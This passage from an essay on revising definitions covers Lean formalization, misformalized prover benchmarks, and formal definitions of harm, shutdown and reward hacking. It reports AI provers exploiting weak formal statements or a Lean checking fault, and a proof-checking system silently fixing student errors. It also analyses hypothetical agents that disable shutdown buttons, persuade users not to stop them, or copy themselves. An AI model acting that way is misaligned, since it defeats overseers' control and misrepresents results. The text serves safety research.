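| Hilbert | Yes, for whole systems of things | Consistency is enough for a legitimate theory |
| Frege | Axioms alone do not settle what a point is | People must already understand the basic terms |
| Shapiro and Roberts | Yes, if it is rigorous | Shapiro doubts that there is always an answer, because earlier use may have left the case open |
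| Frenzel | Yes, by stipulation | It does not aim to capture an earlier notion |
| Zayton | Yes, relative to a logic, a vocabulary or a theory of sets | Unclear, since the new concept may be narrower than the old |
| Tanswell | Possibly, but mathematicians may be using a different concept | Set-theoretic definitions often do not fit practice |
| Lakatos | Only until someone stretches a term | Informal mathematics can count against it |
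| Worrall and Zahar | The proof is secure once the logical terms are fixed | Any remaining doubt concerns the axioms |

Most of these authors would agree that the turns of a square form a group, and none offers a proof that groups capture symmetry. In the middle column, they disagree most sharply about the basic terms, especially "set", but this has little effect on ordinary definitions. Lakatos and his editors can both be right, because he was mainly interested in how people arrive at a definition and they were defending what follows once everyone has agreed on one. The tiled floor is no reason to distrust any theorem about groups, but it is a reason for someone who wants a theory of repeating patterns to choose another definition.

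## How definitions change in machine-checked mathematics

Worrall and Zahar replied to Lakatos that careful analysis can move all doubt about a proof onto its axioms. Proof assistants put this into practice. A user of Lean writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a formal language. Lean turns the proof into explicit inferences, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks every one, as Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. Most users build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems.

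The kernel checks that a proof proves the formal statement, but it cannot check that the statement expresses what its author had in mind, because that is not in the file. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), an audit of problem collections used to test automated provers, stresses this limit. It also describes a fault, since fixed, in the software around the kernel. Before version 4.20.0, one Lean command could report success without a proof that the kernel had checked, and at least three proofs claimed for an AI prover depended on this fault. A wrong definition is harder to notice, since every valid proof about it still passes.

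### A sorting program

Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a program sorts lists of numbers, and defines "sorts" to mean that each number in the output is at most as large as the next. A program that always returns the empty list meets this definition, because an empty list has no neighbouring numbers in the wrong order. The cylinder's faces passed the test about diagonals in the same way.

The programmer then requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input. If this only means that every number in one list also occurs in the other, a program may turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. Each number must instead occur equally often in both lists, which makes the output a rearrangement of the input. For whole numbers, this fully determines the output, since a list has only one arrangement in increasing order.

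"Sorted" is harder to define when a list can contain "not a number" (NaN), the special value computers use for the result of a meaningless calculation such as 0 ÷ 0. Any comparison of size with NaN is false. If "sorted" means that each item is at most as large as the next, no arrangement of 3, NaN and 1 is sorted, so no sorting program can meet the definition. If it means that no item is larger than the next, the list 3, NaN, 1 is already sorted. The two definitions agree about all ordinary numbers, much as the two conditions for primality agree about whole numbers above 1.

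Anyone who knows what sorting is would reject a program that always returns an empty list, so the second clause corrects an omission. But the ordinary use of "sorted" doesn't determine where NaN belongs, so the programmer has to decide. Other complaints have little to do with the meaning of the word. A program that tries every arrangement until it finds the right one does sort, but it can take far too long, since 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements.

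### Dividing by zero

In Lean, 2/0 is 0. Functions in Lean need a value for every input of the right type, so Mathlib gives division a value even when the divisor is 0. For similar reasons, 2 − 3 is 0 among the natural numbers and the real square root of −1 is 0.

This does not lead to a contradiction, because the theorem that (a/b) × b = a requires b ≠ 0, so one cannot infer from 2/0 = 0 that 2 = 0 × 0. Other theorems become simpler. For example, (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c holds for every c, so nobody has to check whether c is 0 before using it. A contributor to *Division and Mod by 0*, a discussion among users of the proof assistant Rocq, argues that nothing is compromised, because in a conventional proof the author has already checked that no divisor is 0, and in those cases the extended division agrees with the ordinary one.

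Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, considers proposals to add a third truth value, "undefined", for statements that contain expressions such as division by zero. He objects that this treats formulas as if they were computations and would require mathematicians to give up classical logic.

Mathlib's division is more like an explication in Carnap's sense, which can overturn a clear case for convenience, than a sharpening, which settles an undecided one. Mathematicians already agreed that 2/0 has no value. The definition is harmless as long as people remember that the symbol has a slightly different meaning, which they sometimes forget.

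*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) discusses a textbook's statement that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. This is true if, as the textbook assumes, every matrix in the set has an inverse. An AI system translated the statement into Lean without that assumption. Mathlib gives 0 as the inverse of any matrix that has none, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the Lean conditions but does not contain the identity, which makes the Lean statement false. Three human reviewers graded the translation's faithfulness 10, 5 and 2.

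Even a simple expression can depend on such conventions. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper about a collection of Lean problems begun at Google DeepMind, gives the example of evaluating 1/2 × 2. Lean infers the type of the numbers from both sides of the equation, so 1 is correct if the answer is given as a fraction, and 0 is correct if it is given as a natural number, because 1/2 then rounds down to 0. The collection now fixes the type of the answer in advance.

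### Three definitions of a scheme

Alexander Grothendieck introduced schemes, a kind of space, in the 1960s, and they have been central to algebraic geometry since. A scheme consists of pieces glued together, each built from a commutative ring, a collection such as the integers whose members one can add and multiply. Buzzard, Hughes and colleagues (2021) describe in *Schemes in Lean* how they defined schemes in Lean three times.

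Their main difficulty was localisation, which enlarges a ring so that one can divide by chosen elements. Allowing division by 2 in the integers gives fractions such as 3/8. Allowing division by 3 as well gives the same fractions as allowing division by 6 from the start, since 1/2 = 3/6 and 1/3 = 2/6. Mathematicians treat the two results as one ring, but the first Lean definition built each localisation as a particular object, so the two routes led to different objects with the same structure. As a result, one line of a proof in the Stacks project, an online reference work, became several hundred lines of Lean.

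For the second definition, the group replaced "the localisation" with a condition that any suitable ring could meet. They knew three equivalent versions of the condition and chose one proposed by the mathematician Neil Strickland. One of the alternatives refers to all rings, so using it often means first constructing a ring with the right properties. Strickland's version involves only the two rings in question. The change shortened the code by hundreds of lines. The third definition replaced separate treatments of sheaves, which record the functions on each part of a space, with a single general one. This version became part of Mathlib.

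Buzzard and his co-authors revised the definition twice because the earlier versions were awkward to use, not in response to a counterexample. They considered even the first version mathematically equivalent to the usual definition, although the proof relied on theorems that nobody had yet formalised. The revisions changed the definition's wording but not which objects it covered, unlike the disputes in Lakatos's history, where mathematicians kept the word "polyhedron" and disagreed about which solids it covered.

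Computer scientists in the Lean community were sceptical of the group's first definition because it was untested and might contain an error. The mathematicians responded by proving that affine schemes, the basic pieces from which schemes are built, are themselves schemes. The proof took considerable work, although the statement sounds trivial. The same theorem appears in *Simple Type Theory is not too Simple* (2021), which defines schemes in Isabelle, a proof assistant with a different logic. Independent definitions that pass the same test are good evidence of adequacy, much as the agreement between Turing's and Church's definitions of computability was.

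### Problems that were too easy

A misformalization is a formal statement that does not express the mathematical claim its author intended. *Formal Conjectures* contains 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open problems. Its maintainers had fixed 291 misformalizations by the time of the paper.

| What went wrong | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lean read the notation differently | 9 | A misplaced bracket |
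| The author overlooked how Lean treats a type or operation | 103 | Natural numbers include 0 |
| The translation misrepresented the source | 140 | A missing condition |
| The source relied on an unstated convention | 23 | "For all large enough N" |
| The problem changed as people repeated it | 15 | "Equal to" in place of "at most" |
| The original problem was mistaken | 1 | A missing upper bound |

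One definition concerned polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3x² + x + 5. The Lean version required every power of x to have an odd coefficient. No polynomial met this requirement, because powers above the highest one that occurs, such as x³ in this example, have coefficient 0. The corrected version applies the requirement only up to the highest power that occurs.

Another correction concerned groups of polynomial growth. Starting from the unit of a group, one counts the members reachable in at most n steps, using a fixed finite set of moves. The group has polynomial growth if this count is at most C·nᵈ for some constants C and d. The integers under addition should qualify, since with steps of 1 in either direction the count is 2n + 1. But the first Lean version also required the bound to hold at n = 0, where the count is 1 and C·0ᵈ is 0 for any positive d, so it excluded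 the integers. The corrected version starts at n = 1.

Some faults were already in the source. In one problem on his list, the mathematician Ben Green takes two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members, and asks whether some sum of a member from each must be composite. The literal answer is no, because when N = 1 both sets can be {1}, and 1 + 1 is prime. Green meant the question for large N, as number theorists would assume.

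The table's last example is Problem 728 in a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. It asks roughly for numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where a + b exceeds n by more than a multiple of log n, and a and b are both larger than εn. If ε is below 1, setting a = b = n for a large n is an easy solution, because both products are then n!·n!. The repaired version excludes this solution by also limiting how far a + b can exceed n. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a Lean proof that Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, produced that January with the help of an answer from GPT-5.2 Pro. According to the paper, this was the first Erdős problem solved autonomously by AI for which nobody had found an earlier solution.

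An unexpectedly short proof has therefore become a warning that a statement may be misformalized. The maintainers regularly run AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, on the collection and report that its results mainly reveal such errors. People may thus revise a statement because somebody has proved it, whereas Lakatos's mathematicians revised their concepts when a counterexample threatened a theorem they believed.

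It can be hard to tell what such a proof achieved. In November 2025, news spread that Aristotle had proved Erdős Problem 124. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, an online discussion that Nguyễn (2025) started, Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to check the formal statement "before everyone goes crazy". Ammanamanchi and colleagues later wrote that Aristotle had exploited a weaker formulation than Erdős intended. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but the proof did not use it. The two accounts may concern different faults. Nobody disputes that the proof is valid, so only comparing the formal statement with what Erdős meant could settle whether it solves his problem.

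Fixing a statement in advance is useful in such disputes. The collection already contained a formal version of the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem about polynomial maps, when mathematicians announced a counterexample. A formal proof against that version confirmed the result, so nobody could suspect that someone had adjusted the definitions to fit.

### How often translation fails

Zhang and colleagues measured the errors language models make when translating textbook mathematics into Lean. They gave 227 university-level statements to GPT-5.2, which could use search tools and Lean's error messages. Lean accepted 198 translations as well formed. Two language models then graded whether each had the right meaning, and rejected 67. A majority of three human reviewers agreed that 54 of those had the wrong meaning, which is at least 27 per cent of the translations Lean accepted.

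When the researchers gave the system Lean's error messages and no other tool, the number of well-formed translations rose from 54 to 203. Graders accepted 127 of these, up from 45, and rejected 76, up from 9. A system that keeps changing a statement until Lean accepts it may end up with a statement that means something else. *LeanSide* (2026) reports a similar effect in a system that checks students' proofs. Experts judged that this system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small error that Lean would not accept, such as omitting the transpose of a matrix, and the system corrected the error instead of reporting it.

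Newer models do much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced well-formed translations of 94.3 and 96.0 per cent of the statements. GPT-5.2, the only grader, rejected 54 of these translations, but two other AI systems reviewed the rejections and found only 4 real errors. They attributed at least 11 of the rejections to the textbook statements, some of which were ambiguous or false as written. These results call for some caution because Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, nobody checked the translations that the grader accepted, and the models may have seen the textbooks in training. If translation errors continue to fall, a larger share of the remaining disagreements will be about what the source meant.

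Measured error rates also depend on who checks the translations. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) reports that a leading translation model had a published accuracy of 97 per cent, but a Lean expert who checked its work found an accuracy of only 67 per cent.

The collections that researchers use to test provers contain errors too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five collections, which together hold about 10,000 problems, many of them duplicates. The checks gave 4,833 warnings, most of which mark only possible errors. In 398 cases the computer certified a fault, such as a counterexample or conditions that nothing can satisfy. One problem required N to be the smallest period of a sequence but did not exclude 0. Every sequence trivially repeats after 0 steps, so no N could meet the condition and any conclusion followed. The researchers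 corrected 20 flawed statements that two provers had failed to prove. One prover then solved 3 of them and the other solved 2. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) identified 16 unprovable statements in miniF2F, one of the five collections.

An audit of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures*, a careful collection, still found 14 unfaithful ones. Of these, 4 were unprovable, 3 were weaker than intended, and 7 had shifted slightly in meaning but were still at least as difficult. *OEIS Open* (2026) argues that conjectures about integer sequences carry less risk because they do not rest on long chains of library definitions. This is plausible, although several of the errors above concern something as basic as 0.

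### Slips and stretches

Most of these revisions correct slips. In 252 of the 291 cases in the table, the informal statement was accurate and explicit, and the formal one failed to match it. Nobody who wrote about polynomials with odd coefficients meant to include the infinitely many zero coefficients. Most of the revisions involving unstated conventions also correct slips. Green's readers, for example, already knew that small values of N did not matter.

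The classification assumes, however, that every problem had an intended meaning for the formal statement to match, which is less clear for some of the sources. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously and that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, worked out the most sensible version of each. Erdős Problem 978 asked whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. Attempts to formalize it led to several new conditions, including that k is not a power of two and that no prime has a (k − 2)th power that divides every value of f. The second condition is plainly necessary, and Erdős may have taken it for granted. The question of whether he had the first in mind may have no answer. Adding the first condition seems closer to sharpening, and the method resembles lemma-incorporation, except that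 the conditions came from attempts to state the problem rather than from a proof.

Mathlib's contributors have also widened some concepts deliberately. A linear map satisfies f(cx) = c·f(x) for every number c. Some important maps on complex vectors satisfy f(cx) = c̄·f(x), where c̄ is c with the sign of its imaginary part reversed. Mathlib's semilinear maps include both kinds, so that one theory can serve for real and complex numbers. Such a change can upset familiar theorems. Applying two linear maps in succession gives another linear map, but applying two maps of the second kind gives a linear map rather than another of the second kind, because reversing the sign twice restores c. The change saved contributors from proving similar theorems twice, much like the change in the treatment of sheaves, and no counterexample had forced it.

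When someone widens a definition in Mathlib, Lean rechecks the proofs that depend on it and immediately flags any that no longer work. Buzzard and colleagues explain that whoever made the change must then repair them. Nineteenth-century mathematicians had no such check when someone counted the picture frame as a polyhedron, so a proof that relied on Euler's formula could stay in a textbook without anyone noticing that it no longer worked.

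When a library definition changes, proofs that use it may fail and so reveal the change. A conjecture has no proof to fail, so it may acquire a new meaning and still compile. *Formal Conjectures* therefore publishes numbered versions, each tied to a particular version of Lean and Mathlib. Its maintainers never correct a published version, even when they know a statement in it is wrong, and put the correction in the next one.

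## Formal definitions of harm, shutdown and reward hacking

Most of the misformalized problems in Lean had a clear informal statement, so people could check the formal version against it and correct the errors. Researchers who want to prove that an AI system is safe need a safety definition, a formal statement of a property that a system must have to count as safe in some respect. They have less to check it against, because they usually start from a word such as "harm" or "control", which people apply confidently to familiar examples without agreeing on a rule. Definitions of harm usually depend on a definition of causation, which researchers have been revising for more than twenty years.

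### Causes and contingencies

Lawyers often use the but-for test, by which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. The test fails when something else would have caused the same outcome anyway. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it, so by this test her throw was not a cause.

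*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2001) proposes a definition that handles such cases. It uses a causal model, which is a list of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables or background conditions. In the bottle example, ST is 1 if Suzy throws and SH is 1 if her rock hits, and BT and BH are the same for Billy. Suzy's rock hits if she throws it, Billy's hits if he throws and hers does not hit, and the bottle shatters if either rock hits. To find what would have happened without Suzy's throw, one sets ST to 0 and recalculates every variable that depends on it.

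The definition applies the but-for test under a contingency, which means supposing that some other variables had particular values as well. An event X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. One can divide the variables into a group Z, which includes X, and a group W, and choose another value for X and some values for W, so that
   - (a) with the new values for X and W, the outcome does not happen, and
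   - (b) with the new values for W but the actual value of X, the outcome does happen, even if one also resets any of the variables in Z to their actual values.
3. No smaller part of the event meets these conditions by itself.

Suzy's throw passes the test. If we suppose that Billy does not throw (W is BT, set to 0), the bottle shatters if Suzy throws and stays intact if she does not. Billy's throw fails the test when we suppose instead that Suzy does not throw. Part (b) allows us to reset BH to its actual value, which is 0 because Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and the bottle then stays intact even though Billy throws.

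### The loaded gun

Hopkins and Pearl soon found an awkward case, in which a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. Let A = 1 if A loads B's gun, B = 1 if B shoots, C = 1 if C loads and shoots, and D = 1 if the prisoner dies. The equation is D = (A and B) or C. In the story, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C loads and shoots his own gun. C's shot plainly caused the death, and A's loading of B's gun did not.

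The 2001 definition nevertheless makes A = 1 a cause. Take the contingency in which B shoots and C does not:

| Supposition | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Contingency, gun not loaded | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Contingency, gun loaded | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only C's value changed, gun loaded | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows satisfy parts (a) and (b). The 2005 version of *Causes and Explanations* strengthened part (b) by requiring that the outcome still happen if only some of the variables in W are changed. The last row fails this requirement, because the prisoner survives if neither B nor C shoots. No other contingency works either, so A's loading the gun is no longer a cause.

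Lakatos's methods apply here if we treat the definition as a conjecture that the events meeting its conditions are exactly the ones people would call causes. Halpern and Pearl accepted the gun as a counterexample, so they were not monster-barring. They tightened the condition that had let it through, which is closest to lemma-incorporation, although they had no proof to show them which condition was at fault.

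Under the 2001 definition, a cause is always a single event, and other researchers had used this to work out how hard it is to compute causes. Halpern and Pearl claimed that the same was true of the repaired 2005 definition, but *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) showed that a cause under that definition can be a combination of events.

Another option is to keep the 2001 definition and describe the story differently. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, adds a variable E for "B fires a loaded gun", so that E = (A and B) and D = (E or C). Part (b) then lets us reset E to its actual value, 0, so the prisoner survives the contingency even though A loads the gun. This is monster-adjustment, much like Matthiessen's discovery of hidden edges on the crested cube. Halpern proved that such additions can always remove a cause that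 the 2001 definition accepts and the 2005 one rejects. He conceded that the added variables may be unnatural, for example when engineers use causation to locate software errors and the program's specification determines the variables.

Adding variables to a model can also change whether an event counts as a cause. Halpern constructed an endless series of models, each of which keeps all the relations among the variables of the one before, in which the same event alternates between being a cause and not being one. Each definition settles every case within a given model, but people have to choose the model.

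### Normality and freezing

In another awkward case, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard, who does not know this, puts an antidote in it, and the victim survives. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the survival. But the 2001 and 2005 definitions make it a cause, because in the contingency where the coffee is poisoned, the victim survives only if the bodyguard adds the antidote.

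The equation in this story, "the victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote", has the same form as "the forest burns if lightning strikes or an arsonist drops a match". Most people who hear that lightning struck and the arsonist dropped a match would call the lightning a cause of the fire, so no definition that uses only the equations can agree with both judgments. Halpern therefore added information about what is normal. In the version he developed with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, a contingency counts only if the resulting situation is at least as normal as the actual one, and poisoned coffee is less normal than unpoisoned coffee. This resembles exception-barring, since the but-for test is unchanged but applies only to a safer class of contingencies. It also makes the verdict depend on normality, which people have not defined as exactly as the equations.

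*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) changes the definition again, so that contingencies may now only freeze variables at their actual values. In the gun example, B = 0 and C = 1 whatever we freeze, so the prisoner dies whether or not A loads the gun, and A's loading it is not a cause. Suzy's throw is still a cause, because if we freeze BH at its actual value of 0 (Billy's rock did not hit), the bottle survives when Suzy does not throw. Part (b) becomes unnecessary, since it follows from the other conditions.

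Halpern and Pearl considered and rejected this restriction in 2001 because they thought some genuine causes appear only when other variables take values they did not actually have. In the forest fire example, for instance, lightning and a match both occur, and either would have been enough to start the fire. Freezing other variables at their actual values never makes the fire depend on just one of them, so under the 2015 definition neither is a cause by itself, but the two together are. Halpern replies that what people call a cause is often what his definition treats as part of one.

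A lamp has three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, and is on if at least two switches match. The first switch is at 1 and the others are at −1, so the first seems irrelevant. The earlier definitions of causation still count its position as a cause, while the newer one does not. The rule can also be described as the lamp being on when some position is unused. This is mathematically equivalent, but it makes the first switch seem to matter. Halpern thinks the second description needs extra variables for the mechanism.

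The table gives the verdicts without considerations of normality, based on the simplest model of each story except the bottle, where the model includes SH and BH.

| Event | 2001 | 2005 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy throws first | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| A loads a gun that B does not fire | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Lightning strikes when a match would have been enough | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause |
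| Bodyguard adds an antidote, but there is no poison | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause |
| First switch is at 1 while the others match | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |

Halpern's 2015 revision is closer to Carnap's explication than to any of Lakatos's methods. The new definition is simpler and gives better verdicts in several cases, but it no longer captures a clear case, the lightning. Halpern wrote that he knew of no convincing way to argue that a definition of causation is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful.

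### Whether the definition of causation has settled

The 2015 definition has become a common starting point, but work on alternatives continues. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) adopts it, while *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) sets out all three versions. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) gives a more abstract definition that includes the 2015 one as a special case. According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), researchers are still proposing definitions and finding counterexamples to them, and some philosophers now argue for accepting several notions of causation.

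The judgments that people use to test definitions can change too. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (Beckers 2026) examines seven definitions that Holger Andreas and Mario Günther published between 2020 and 2025. One of their main examples is a switch that sends a train down one of two tracks that later rejoin, so that the train arrives either way. Another is preemption, in which one process produces the outcome and stops a backup from doing so. Beckers finds that Andreas and Günther first distinguished these examples by the structure of the examples' equations and later by whether some events deviate from a default, and that their verdicts on several variants changed as a result. Yet they repeatedly supported their definitions by citing how intuitive their verdicts were.

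Beckers also proves that the seventh definition is equivalent to the fifth, although Andreas and Günther had assigned them to competing types of theory. He then gives an equivalent counterfactual version, which belongs to the type they rejected. The fact that several definitions share an extension is weaker evidence here than the good evidence it provided for Turing's definition of computability, because Andreas and Günther wrote both the fifth and seventh definitions, and their earlier definitions had a different extension.

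### Harm as a cause of a worse outcome

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses the 2015 definition of causation to define harm. Earlier attempts had gone so badly that the philosopher Ben Bradley called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with better-behaved notions. Beckers and colleagues think machines need a definition more than people do, because people without one still have an informal understanding of harm.

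Their definition uses a number, called a utility, to measure how good an outcome is for a person, and compares it with a default utility. Roughly, an action harms someone if the outcome's utility for them is below the default, and taking that action instead of some alternative caused that outcome instead of a better one.

In one of their examples, a self-driving car finds a stationary car in its path. It will hit the other car in 8 seconds, but its driver, Bob, is supposed to have 10 seconds to take over after a warning. The car steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob less severely than a collision would have. We can assign utilities of 1 to no injury, 0.6 to the fence and 0.1 to the collision, and set the default to 1. If the only alternative was the collision, the car did not harm Bob, because no alternative had a better outcome. Bob claims that, if warned, he could have swerved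 round the stationary car unhurt. If he is right, steering into the fence rather than warning him caused an injury rather than no injury, and the car harmed him. Under this definition, whether the car harmed Bob depends on what he would have done if warned.

The definition of harm proposed by Beckers and colleagues doesn't resolve disputes about the default, the baseline against which an outcome is compared. Suppose a hospital's software overlooks an operable brain tumour that a doctor would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what a doctor would have achieved. The hospital replies that the software makes fewer mistakes overall, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes that were possible under the policy of using it. Beckers and colleagues consider it an advantage that their definition traces the disagreement to the default. But before an engineer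 can prove that a system does no harm, somebody must choose a default for each situation, and the proof can't justify that choice.

### The officer and the soldier

Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), defined harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action. Only a shortfall counts as harm, so a benefit to one person cannot cancel a harm to another. They object that the definition of Beckers and colleagues counts a mere failure to help as harm.

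Their main example concerns an officer who could rescue a drowning soldier but does not. A gunman then shoots and kills the soldier in the water. If the officer had rescued the soldier, that gunman would not have fired, but another would have shot and killed the soldier.

The 2015 definition of causation lets us hold the other gunman fixed at what he actually did, which was not to fire. A rescue would then save the soldier, because the first gunman would not fire either. The officer's inaction therefore caused the death, and it harmed the soldier if the default is any better than death. Beckers and colleagues need such a default, because otherwise the gunman who killed the soldier would not have harmed him. The same calculation made Suzy's throw a cause of the broken bottle, with Billy's rock in place of the other gunman.

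Richens and his co-authors calculate that the officer's inaction causes zero total harm, because the soldier dies in any case. Its direct harm, which they calculate by holding both gunmen's actions fixed, is also zero, since the first gunman still fires. Holding only the second gunman's action fixed would give a positive result, but they think this is not the comparison people have in mind.

Beckers and colleagues have an example that favours their own approach. A military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake, but a rebel group would otherwise have killed all the refugees. The total harm of the bombing is zero, although the drone clearly harmed the refugees. The direct harm is not zero, because it excludes the rebels' attack, which did not take place. The approach of Richens and his co-authors can therefore give the expected answer in both stories, but its user has to know which kind of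 harm to calculate.

Defenders of Beckers and colleagues could appeal to normality and say that a rescue after which the other gunman holds his fire contradicts the story. Halpern makes a similar reply about an assassin who adds poison only because a bodyguard has added the antidote. But the 2015 definition makes Suzy's throw a cause only by supposing that Billy's accurate rock misses an intact bottle, which is hardly more normal. I doubt that one rule about normality will exclude the first supposition and keep the second without being tailored to them.

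Causal and counterfactual definitions of harm both remain in use. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) divides definitions of harm into these two kinds. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) uses its own variant of the counterfactual definition for software that offers an expert a short list of possible answers. The software causes harm if the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with the list. Nobody can observe the same expert answering the same question both with and without the list, so data alone do not determine how often this happens. Under further assumptions, one can calculate bounds on the frequency.

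### Conditions for shutdown

Nate Soares and colleagues brought the term "corrigibility" into AI safety in 2015 to describe a system's cooperation with human attempts to correct it. They considered an agent with a goal and a shutdown button. They required the agent to shut down when someone presses the button, to neither prevent nor cause the press, and to ensure that any new systems it builds also obey the button. Otherwise it should pursue its goal. The requirement about new systems covers the program in the opening section that copies itself to another machine before it halts.

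An ordinary goal conflicts with these requirements. If finishing the task is worth 10 to the agent and being shut down is worth 1, the agent has a reason to disable the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues considered a remedy called utility indifference, which adds a compensation of 9 when someone presses the button, so that the agent gains nothing by preventing the press. But the agent also gains nothing by keeping the button in working order, so it will take out the button's wires if they would help it finish the task slightly better. The remedy therefore meets the requirement that prompted it without achieving that requirement's purpose, and Soares and colleagues left the problem open.

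Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, in *Human Control* (2023), start from two ways in which people can lose control of a system that has a stop button. The system may ignore the instruction to stop, or it may improperly influence the decision to give it. A chatbot could obey the button perfectly and still talk its user out of pressing it. Their definition, shutdown instructability, has three conditions:

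- *Obedience.* The system stops when the user tells it to.
- *Vigilance.* The user tells it to stop whenever, given what they know, they can expect to be worse off if it continues.
- *Caution.* Stopping the system does not itself leave the user worse off.

They prove that a system meeting these conditions benefits the user. We can count the user's situation without the system as 0. If the user presses the button, obedience ensures that the system stops, and caution ensures that the expected result is at least 0. If the user does not press it, vigilance ensures that the expected result of continuing is at least 0. The average over both cases is therefore at least 0.

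Shutdown instructability is a proof-generated concept. Each step of the argument uses one of its conditions, and dropping any condition allows a counterexample. A system without obedience ignores the button, and one that undermines vigilance persuades its user that all is well. An autopilot that switches itself off in mid-air on request is obedient but not cautious. The copying program seems to violate obedience if the copy counts as the same system, and caution if the copy counts as a separate system that harms the user. Carey and Everitt admit that vigilance and caution are "value-laden concepts", so checking them requires knowing what is good for the user.

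They separate this property from two related ones. Roughly, a system has shutdown alignment if it stops in the cases where a vigilant user would want it to, and it is non-obstructive if it leaves the user no worse off than if it had been switched off. A system could have either property while ignoring its user's instructions, if it judged the user's interests well. Whether that counts as human control depends on whether people want control for its own sake or for its results, which the theorem cannot settle.

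A less demanding definition makes other proofs possible. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) counts an agent as not resisting shutdown if it eventually goes to a shutdown state. The agent may therefore delay shutdown, or influence the decision to shut it down, as long as it shuts down later. The paper acknowledges this and recommends shutdown instructability to readers who object to it. It aimed to show when a safe agent remains safe in a similar setting, and it still described corrigibility as an open problem.

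Aran Nayebi proposed a different approach in 2025, giving the agent several separate goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch accessible, telling the truth, having little impact, and only then doing its task. Ranking access to the switch above the task addresses the problem of the dismantled button. He also showed that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary agent that an attacker has modified will ever violate these requirements, because such a method would also solve Turing's halting problem. He therefore restricted the question to a limited number of steps, which makes it decidable. This is exception-barring, supported here by a proof. These researchers have added properties that people might want from a shutdown button more than they have corrected one another, and no single definition has become standard.

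### Reward hacking

Engineers often train a system by giving it a numerical reward and letting it find the behaviour that earns the most. The reward is usually a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the engineers want. Researchers call it reward hacking when the system earns a high proxy reward in ways that defeat the engineers' purpose.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) gave the first formal definition of the term. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A proxy reward is unhackable if a change of policy that increases the expected proxy reward never decreases the expected true reward.

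This condition turned out to be very strict. Suppose a system chooses once among three actions:

| Action | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 2 |
| c | 3 | 3 |

The proxy ranks the actions correctly, so a system that maximizes it will choose c, the best action. But the proxy is hackable, because switching from a policy that chooses a or c by tossing a coin to one that always chooses b raises the expected proxy reward from 1.5 to 2 and lowers the expected true reward from 1.5 to 1.

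The example is typical because expected reward is a weighted average of the rewards for individual actions, so two rewards that are spaced differently will rank some mixtures of actions differently. Skalse and colleagues proved that when all such mixtures are allowed, a proxy that does not rank all policies exactly as the true reward does can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant. They then restricted attention to deterministic policies, or to finite sets of policies, where useful unhackable proxies exist. In the example, the proxy is unhackable if the system must choose a, b or c rather than a mixture. This is exception-barring, and its usual weakness is that training may not stay within the safe class.

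In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues changed the concept of reward hacking instead. They compare the system with a base policy, such as typical human driving for a self-driving car. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy. On their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

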